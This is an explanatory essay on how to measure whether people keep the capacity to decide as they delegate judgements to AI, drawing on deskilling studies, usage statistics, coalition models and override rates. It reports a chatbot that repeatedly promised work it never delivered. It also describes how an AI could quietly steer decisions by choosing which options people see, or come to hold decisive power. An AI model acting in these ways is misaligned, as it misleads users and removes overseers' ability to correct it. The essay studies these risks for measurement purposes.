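# Measuring collective human decision-making capacity as decisions are delegated to AI

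## What collective decision-making capacity is and how delegation could weaken it

Collective decision-making capacity is the ability of a population and its institutions to reach, check and revise sound decisions by human judgement when they need to. Doctors, judges, engineers, officials and voters all contribute to it, and many of them now delegate part of their work to AI. Delegation here means letting an AI system make a judgement that a person would otherwise have made, either outright or by recommending one that people normally accept. This often improves the decision, but it may also leave people less able to decide without AI. That loss could go unnoticed for years because the decisions made with AI would still be good.

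Colonoscopy is a concrete example. An endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. Software can now scan the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials, then examine how doctors perform when the software is off. Four Polish centres installed it at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date.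 The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before installation, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

So assisted performance (how well people do a task with the AI available) and unaided performance (how well the same people do it with the AI removed) can move in opposite directions. It is less certain that they did so here. The gain and the loss come from different groups of doctors, and the Polish study is a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period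 of using similar software and found no clear loss. The experienced endoscopists found sizeable polyps in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. But the uncertainty around that result includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. The colonoscopy evidence makes the problem plausible but does not yet establish it.

### The four parts of capacity

A sound decision depends partly on individual competence, such as an endoscopist's skill at spotting abnormalities or a judge's ability to read a statute. Much of it also depends on things beyond the person who makes the decision. These include institutional know-how, the working knowledge that an organisation holds in its staff, routines and records. In a hospital, this covers how to train a newcomer and whom to call when a case looks odd, and much of it isn't written in any manual.

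Both draw on shared public knowledge, the explanations, data and worked solutions that anyone can consult and correct. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) treats this knowledge as a public good that depends on steady human contributions, which could decline if people take their questions to an AI system and publish nothing.

The last part is deliberation among independent judges, who form their views separately and then argue. Their independence can make the group more accurate than any one member. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time. If all three copy the same AI system, and it is right 80% of the time, the panel is also right only 80% of the time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same point about humanity as a whole, whose resilience has depended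 on having many parts that do not all fail together. It defines control at this scale as the "collective capacity to set and reset goals", which is close to the sense of capacity used here, though broader.

Other authors divide this capacity into similar parts. Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the policy institute RAND, write that an organisation would need human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure" to take decisions back from AI. They include three of the four parts, leaving out public knowledge.

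Collective decision-making capacity does not require everyone to be able to do everything. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares delegating to AI with representative democracy, in which citizens can safely hand lawmaking to representatives as long as enough citizens can still understand, criticise and replace those representatives. The equivalent for AI is a society in which some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, and the people affected can challenge the results.

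### What capacity is easily confused with

Good decisions today are weak evidence of capacity. A hospital that ran the detection software on every patient would see its results improve but would never observe its clinicians' unaided detection rate. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this "capability masking", in which visible output stays high while the human ability behind it declines. Most audits of AI systems check whether individual decisions were accurate or biased. These checks are necessary, but they cannot show what people learn not to do when they repeatedly rely on AI, a question raised in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*

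Formal authority can also be a misleading sign of decision-making capacity. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Users who must approve one request after another from an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) tend to stop reading what they approve, though they remain legally responsible for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which people keep their formal powers over society but have lost their effective influence.

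The amount of AI use is the easiest of these quantities to count, but it too is a poor proxy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had learned with detection software to others who had learned conventionally, and the first group later did better on standard quality measures. The comparison included only six doctors, so it is weak evidence about training, but it shows that heavy use and growing skill can go together. It also seems possible for light use to weaken skill, for example if a firm uses AI only for the routine tasks from which its junior staff used to learn.

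### Bainbridge's irony

The basic mechanism predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, describes how engineers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs require abilities that operators acquired by running the plant themselves, and automation takes away that practice.

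Operators who monitor a process instead of running it lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Operators' knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because this kind of knowledge develops only through acting and seeing the result. Operators also become less aware of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no such time. Because the alarm sounds when something unusual is wrong, taking over then requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day did.

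Monitoring the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. A more basic problem is that the designers installed the machine because it decides better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable overall. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in human training.

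Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts of losing focus. The analogy with process control is also imperfect, because a lawyer who edits an AI draft still gets some practice by reading and rewriting it. Only tests can show how much skill this preserves. Under the proposed mechanism, skill should decline where practice disappears and nobody replaces it, so the loss is not inevitable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulators.

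### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the tasks on which a learner would have practised. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms together, along with a third, mis-skilling, for cases where people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were sound method.

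Never-skilling is harder to measure than deskilling. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after, as the Polish and Norwegian teams did. People who never learned a skill have no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare one generation of learners with another, and generations differ in many other ways. Never-skilling probably also does more lasting damage. A lapsed expert may recover with practice and can teach in the meantime, but a profession whose younger members never learned the skill has to rebuild it from records or from its retired members. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

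### Why researchers began asking for metrics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from particular jobs to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that human influence over society shrinks step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less cooperative. If AI supplies the work, the systems depend less on people, and people lose some of their ability to steer them. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The effects also spread between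 systems, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that favour replacing more.

Ordinary statistics could miss all of this, because output might grow quickly while people's influence over it shrank. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for direct measures of human influence. For the economy, they suggest measuring the share of output that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they propose the share of widely consumed content that humans create. For politics, they propose the role of AI in forming policy and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that no outside reference point exists for how well an economy or a state serves its people. They also don't settle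 how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

A population could lose decision-making capacity and still keep its influence for a while, or its citizens could remain capable but no longer be consulted. Capacity and influence are connected, though, because people need capacity to notice that their influence is shrinking and to do something about it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technical progress and neglect how societies absorb and shape a technology. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it hardly weakens the case for measuring, since we need measurements to find out whether institutions are adapting.

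As of 2026, efforts to measure collective decision-making capacity have barely begun. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, state that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion, and propose some of their own, which concern the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes society-wide effects of weakened individual autonomy as highly speculative and says methods for detecting them are lacking. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reached a similar view in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which also calls capacity "currently undermeasured" because the standard frameworks count investments, institutions and training programmes, and pay little attention to how AI use affects skill.

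### The case that lost skills need not matter

People have made this complaint about tools before. Crooked Timber's *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)* (2026) quotes the oldest well-known version, from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where a speaker warns that writing will "produce forgetfulness" and give pupils only the appearance of wisdom. Writing may have weakened memory, but hardly anyone would give it up to get that memory back. Pocket calculators seem to have weakened mental arithmetic in a similar way, and engineering did not collapse as a result.

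Specialisation further strengthens the case for delegation. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces passages from an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that human capability lies in networks as much as in individuals. Nobody can make a pencil alone, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, who each know only a small part of the process. If people have always prospered by forgetting how to do what others do for them, they should also welcome delegating tasks to AI.

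This argument is largely right about individuals, and it is a good reason to define capacity collectively. The argument fails when the tool is absent or wrong, or when people need to judge the tool itself.

The simplest case is that the system doing the work becomes unavailable, because a network fails or a supplier withdraws a product, and the work still has to be done. When people specialise, this is usually manageable because somebody else has the missing skill. In the pencil network, for example, a forester still knows about trees. Delegation to AI could leave no human with the skill, and a society that wanted to guard against this would have to deliberately keep some people in practice.

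People who rely on a tool need to be able to notice when its output is wrong. Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, argues that people without a feel for numbers cannot use even a calculator responsibly, because they won't notice when they have typed in the wrong figure. Checking AI output is a larger problem, and people are not naturally good at it. They tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already had a favorable view of AI.

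Both problems shrink as AI becomes more reliable, but the remaining failures will be rarer and stranger, and Bainbridge expected unpractised people to do worst with failures of that kind. Greater reliability also does not help with the last condition, because somebody still has to decide whether to adopt a system, what it should aim for and when to replace it. Calculators did not raise these questions because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, they did the arithmetic and left people to work out when and why to use them. AI systems increasingly do that part too. People could ask a second AI system to judge the first, but they would still need a way to judge the second.

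### Terms for judging a measurement

Validity is how well a measure reflects what it is meant to measure. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, counted polyps of at least 5 mm, whether or not they were adenomas. It could therefore have missed a decline in the detection of adenomas under 5 mm, which the Polish measure would have caught.

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of concern does, and a lagging indicator changes with it or after it. Adenoma detection is a leading indicator for bowel cancer, because doctors who find more adenomas now prevent more cancers later. The number of cancers is a lagging indicator.

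A stock is a quantity at a moment, and flows are what enters and leaves it over a period:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

Suppose a profession has 3,000 skilled members, and each year 100 retire and 100 newcomers qualify. If newcomers stop learning to work unaided, 2,500 of the 3,000 members will still have that skill five years later. A survey of the whole profession would then show only a modest decline, but testing new entrants would have shown in the first year that none of them had the skill.

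## Measuring how much deciding is handed to AI

Companies that run AI systems hold the most direct records of delegation, because every conversation leaves a transcript. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, regularly publishes statistics from its transcripts, and in 2026 it let a few outside research groups study them too.

### Turning transcripts into a percentage

Nobody can read a million private conversations, so a language model reads them instead. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers draw a random sample and write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back. Claude answers every question for every conversation. Software then tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity. Researchers see only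 totals and short descriptions of each group, never the conversations. A measure of delegation is then a simple fraction:

delegation share = conversations in which the AI acts or judges in the user's place ÷ all conversations classified

With a million conversations, a share near 50% has a sampling error of only about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how the question defines delegation and how well the model applies that definition.

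*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study of about 250,000 Claude conversations, used a classifier with five levels of human control, from an AI that handles the task alone to one that needs a person's continuous involvement. The middle level is an equal partnership "outperforming either alone", but a transcript doesn't show how well either would have done alone, so assigning this level involves guesswork. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. But more than half of the conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

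### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In directive conversations, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and in feedback loops, the user mostly sends the work back for changes. The other three count as augmentation, in which users refine work with Claude, ask it to check something they have done, or ask it to explain something.

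In November 2025, 52% of conversations on the consumer website Claude.ai counted as augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic (2026) reported in the index's March edition that the share had risen slightly by February, because people asked Claude to check work and explain things a little more often. Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API) delegate more. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of API use as automation, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai use. By February 2026, automation on the API had fallen sharply.

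These changes do not show that people were taking decisions back, because coding work was moving over the same months from the website to the API, where Claude does more of it unsupervised. Suppose that 50 of 100 website conversations are automated, and ten of the automated ones move to a coding tool. The website's automation share falls from 50% to 44% (40 of 90), although people are delegating as much as before. The fall on the API may also be partly an artefact. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came to make up a large share of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small calls, which the index labels as separate tasks.

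A bigger problem is that these categories describe the form of a conversation and only loosely track who made the judgments. Translating a document counts as automation, yet in the June edition Anthropic (2026) rated translations among the tasks that leave Claude the least to decide. If someone spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to leave their husband and then does what it recommends, the conversation would probably count as augmentation. The PYMNTS headline equates augmentation with human oversight, but classifying a conversation as augmentation doesn't show that a human oversaw the decision.

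The June edition measures delegation more closely by rating, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides by itself. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. For instance, producing a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation, but only one human prompt in the median Claude Code session.

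Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made individual decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to the user or to Claude, and separated planning (what to do, and what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change, what code to write). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is probably the most informative of the index-style measures because it separates the two kinds of decision. A person who no longer writes code but still decides what the program must do has given up much less than someone who has handed over both.

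### The study of 1.5 million conversations

The Economic Index is mostly about work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead people to believe, judge or do things at odds with reality or with their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for distortion, and distinguished three kinds:

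- Reality distortion potential, where Claude could give the user a false picture of the world, for example by confirming a belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential, where the user hands a moral judgement to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over a decision or act that depends on their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

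Value judgement distortion and action distortion both involve delegation, but reality distortion does not have to, since Claude can mislead someone who has not asked it to decide anything.

The study also tracked four "amplifying factors" that may make distortions more likely. Authority projection means treating Claude as a superior whose guidance is final. Attachment means having a strong emotional bond with it. Reliance and dependency means needing it to manage daily life. Vulnerability means being in a crisis or other serious distress.

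A small model first filtered out conversations where none of this could matter, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as a share of all conversations:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
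| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The moderate column may matter more for delegation. Nearly one conversation in a hundred has moderate action distortion potential, the level at which people regularly hand over significant but separate decisions.

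The rates depend heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society and culture. In software development, which accounts for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. An overall average could therefore change just because more or fewer programmers were using Claude. Distortion potential generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor.

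In a few transcripts, the potential had apparently been realized. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Another 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret taking Claude's advice have little reason to come back and say so.

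To study the trend, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, since Anthropic keeps older conversations only if they were rated. Moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. It could also come from a change in who gives ratings, because as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people press thumbs down over broken code, and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people are delegating more.

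In the same sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential, of all three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where the transcript showed that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs. This is weak evidence that people enjoy delegating and regret it later, because the comparison is between different conversations. The classifier also recognised these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, which almost guarantees low ratings. The result for reality distortion doesn't have this problem, and it is more troubling. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations above average, so a measure based on satisfaction would count these conversations as successes.

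### Delegation inside one organisation

All of these percentages are shares of AI conversations. They cannot measure what share of all decisions people delegate, because decisions made without AI leave no transcript. A single organisation can come closer, since it knows roughly what work it does in total. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

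An increase that large in six months is unlikely to be just noise, but the level depends on what counts as leading. The same 26% could mean that Claude leads many small experiments while people choose the research programme, or that Claude increasingly chooses the programme too. The estimate also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so AI systems judged how much of the work AI had led.

Another way to measure delegation in an organisation is to compare the amount of work AI does with the time people have to check it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Whatever the exact share of research that Claude led, people could no longer check the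 work by reading all of it, and employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

### Why adoption does not equal disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost control over something important, or they might be getting more done.

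Anthropic's coding data support the objection. Each prompt from a user whom the classifier rated as an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. If the number of delegated actions measured lost control, the experts would have lost the most, yet they were apparently the best at steering Claude. However, Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may themselves let an agent run for longer.

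Adoption figures still help show where to look, since people are unlikely to lose a skill to AI on tasks they still do themselves. But they need to be combined with other measures, and the LessWrong post suggests several. One is to plant errors and see whether the human overseer catches them, which tests the checking directly. The others are to interview users, ask whether they feel disempowered, and find out how well they can predict what the system will do.

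Interviews can reveal what transcripts leave out. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Participants most commonly reported feeling more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling sustained their use more than accuracy did. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly promised her one, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much overall. People with less stable lives tended to report larger gains and to use AI in more sensitive parts of their lives.

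This makes usage figures harder to interpret. If people keep the uses that make them feel more in control, heavy use will tend to go with a feeling of control, whether or not they actually have more control. Beacock and colleagues caution that such feelings may not turn into lasting ability or real influence. Some participants also had doubts, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers, some of whom worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude. So interviews can pick up early unease, but only from people who have noticed a problem.

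Larger self-report surveys have the same weakness. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to their usage. Overall, 68% said they were learning more with AI. Those who delegated most were about as likely as everyone else to say so, and more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. This is some evidence that delegation doesn't stop people learning, but Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people report learning more. The survey also left out infrequent users.

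*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people make separate judgements about how much work an AI should carry out, how closely they want to stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should make the consequential decisions. Surveys would be more informative if they asked about each of these, because they could then distinguish people who have delegated only the execution of a task from those who have delegated the decisions. They would still record only what people believe they have delegated.

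Prediction is the most promising of the three because it has right and wrong answers. Researchers could show users a task, ask them what the AI will produce or where it will go wrong, and score their answers against what it does. The LessWrong post says an artist is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting an image generator is closer to picking from what comes out. But people can predict things they can't control, as a passenger can predict a train's route. A good score would show that users understood the system, but researchers would need a separate test of whether they could steer it or do without it.

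### What usage records leave out

Almost all of these figures describe one provider's users. Other assistants behave differently and attract different people, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between them. The outside research groups also could not access business customers' data, so their results are weak evidence about delegation within hospitals, courts or ministries, where a loss of collective capacity would do the most damage.

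Outsiders cannot easily check the numbers, either. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so another company could repeat the study on its own users, but the conversations have to stay private. If a badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong category, nobody can read them to find the mistake. Anthropic removed one of an Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. It also warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. If asked to infer people's attitudes to running, for example, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. Claude will also report a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one.

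Classifier error matters most when the thing counted is rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe counts as agreement. Wrongly rating one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% the study found. The classifier for authority projection also made visible mistakes, flagging users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master". The study's rough ordering of subjects is more trustworthy than its exact rates.

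Even a perfect classifier would not measure skill. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude most deskilling from their definition, giving the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS. This exclusion is reasonable for an individual, but transcripts cannot show whether a population still has enough people who can navigate without GPS. A doctor who accepts Claude's diagnosis because she had already reached it herself may leave the same transcript as one who could never have reached it.

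## Measuring whether humans still decide

Organisations that use AI are better placed than the companies that run it to find out whether people still evaluate its recommendations before accepting them. A hospital, for example, has rules about who has the final say, and it may keep a log of the AI recommendations its staff accept and reject. The log might show whether the people with the final say exercise it.

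### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They use its concept of a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the decision, whatever everyone else wants. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Arrow's decisive coalitions*, credit the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who applied it to voters. Moon and Boudreaux apply it to groups that include AI systems.

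In a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, any three or more members who agree form a decisive coalition. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive, so the minimal coalitions here are the ten groups of exactly three.

If AI systems take over two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is all human. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and both AIs. Any three people could carry a decision before, but the three who remain must now be unanimous or win the vote of at least one AI.

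| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each seat given to an AI lowers the human share of the seats by one fifth of the total, but the number of all-human coalitions that can decide falls unevenly. It falls most when AI gets its first seat, even though people still outnumber it four to one. Once AIs hold three seats, no all-human coalition can decide, and the AIs can decide without any human votes.

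Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the make-up of the minimal coalitions, their size, and the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups have the power to decide. Size can change even if make-up doesn't. If the committee gave no seats to AI but automated much of its work and shrank to three people, every minimal coalition would still be all human, but two people could decide what used to take three. The distribution can also change while size stays the same. If one AI took a single seat alongside four people and had a veto, the minimal coalitions would still have three members, but all six of them would include the AI, and no group of people could decide anything without it.

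These examples also illustrate two of the model's three pathways to people losing control. Shrinking the committee is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in deciding, and giving seats to AI is AI enfranchisement. Both could lead to what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members could settle anything by agreeing among themselves, and nobody else could settle anything without all of them. If the coalition had only one member, that member would be what social choice theorists call a dictator.

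In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. If AIs made up the coalition, they would have to agree to hand power back. People might also have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. How much these practical obstacles matter would depend on what an institution had kept in reserve.

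The metrics are easiest to apply where voting rules are written down and AI systems formally hold votes, but such cases are rare. More often, the AI only recommends and an official signs every decision. On paper, that official is an all-human decisive coalition of one. This description is wrong if the official accepts every recommendation unread, and correcting it requires evidence of how the official behaves.

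### When an AI writes the shortlist

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but determines which options people vote on. Suppose a five-person committee must choose a hospital site. Two members prefer the north site, then the east, then the south. Two others prefer east, then south, then north. The fifth prefers south, then north, then east.

An AI reviews the three sites and passes two to the committee. If it leaves out the south site, north beats east by three votes to two. If it leaves out north, east beats south by four to one. If it leaves out east, south beats north by three to two. The AI can therefore make any of the three sites win by choosing which one to drop, even though the committee members always vote freely and sincerely.

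Counting votes would not reveal any of this, because the committee still has five human voters and ten all-human minimal coalitions of three, as it did before the AI arrived. Agenda control also doesn't depend on the unusual circular preferences in this example. If the AI never listed a fourth site that all five members would have liked best, they would choose another site and might never know. Boudreaux calls this pathway "practically invisible" for that reason.

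A count of coalitions can account for agenda control only if it covers the whole procedure, including the stage at which somebody narrows the options. An organisation could also test for agenda control. In a random sample of decisions, staff would return some of the options the AI had excluded to the list, unmarked, and record how often the committee chose one. The more often it did, the more the AI's filter would be affecting the outcome. This works where a full list of options exists, as with job applications or building sites. It is much harder when the AI drafts the options itself, because nobody has a list of what it left out.

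### What an override rate can hide

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is the cheapest of these to collect because the software usually records it. It is also easy to misread, because it mixes the errors that reviewers catch with the correct outputs that they wrongly reject:

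override rate = (AI error rate × detection rate) + (AI accuracy × false rejection rate)

Here the detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Two hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 cases, and reviewers in both reject 2% of correct outputs. In Office A, the AI errs in 3% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. In Office B, the AI errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 25% of the errors.

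| Per 10,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 250 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 194 | 180 |
| Total overrides | 434 | 430 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 750 |

Both offices report an override rate of about 4.3%, though Office B lets through more than 12 times as many errors.

Tracking the override rate over time, as Boudreaux recommends, does not solve the problem. Suppose an office uses an AI that errs in 10% of cases, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors but also override 2% of the correct decisions. The override rate is 9.8%. If the AI improves until it errs in only 3% of cases, the rate falls to 4.3%. The rate also falls to 4.3% if the AI stays the same but the reviewers become careless and catch only 25% of the errors. A government that saw this decline across its agencies could not tell from the rate alone whether the AI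 had improved or the reviewers had become careless.

A high override rate can be just as ambiguous. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of the alerts did not matter for the patient concerned, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten from habit leaves the same log as one who overrides nine in ten after judging each alert.

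Careless approvals may also do harm beyond the case at hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the errors they let through.

### Planting known errors

The override rate is ambiguous because it depends on three unknowns. To separate them, an organisation can measure detection directly by giving reviewers some outputs it knows are wrong.

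Airports have tested security screeners with fictional threats for decades. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for a whole career without seeing one, so supervisors can't judge screeners by the bombs they find. Instead, software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. After the screener has raised the alarm or missed the threat, the software reveals that it was fictional. This lets supervisors measure how often screeners detect threats, while giving screeners practice at recognising them.

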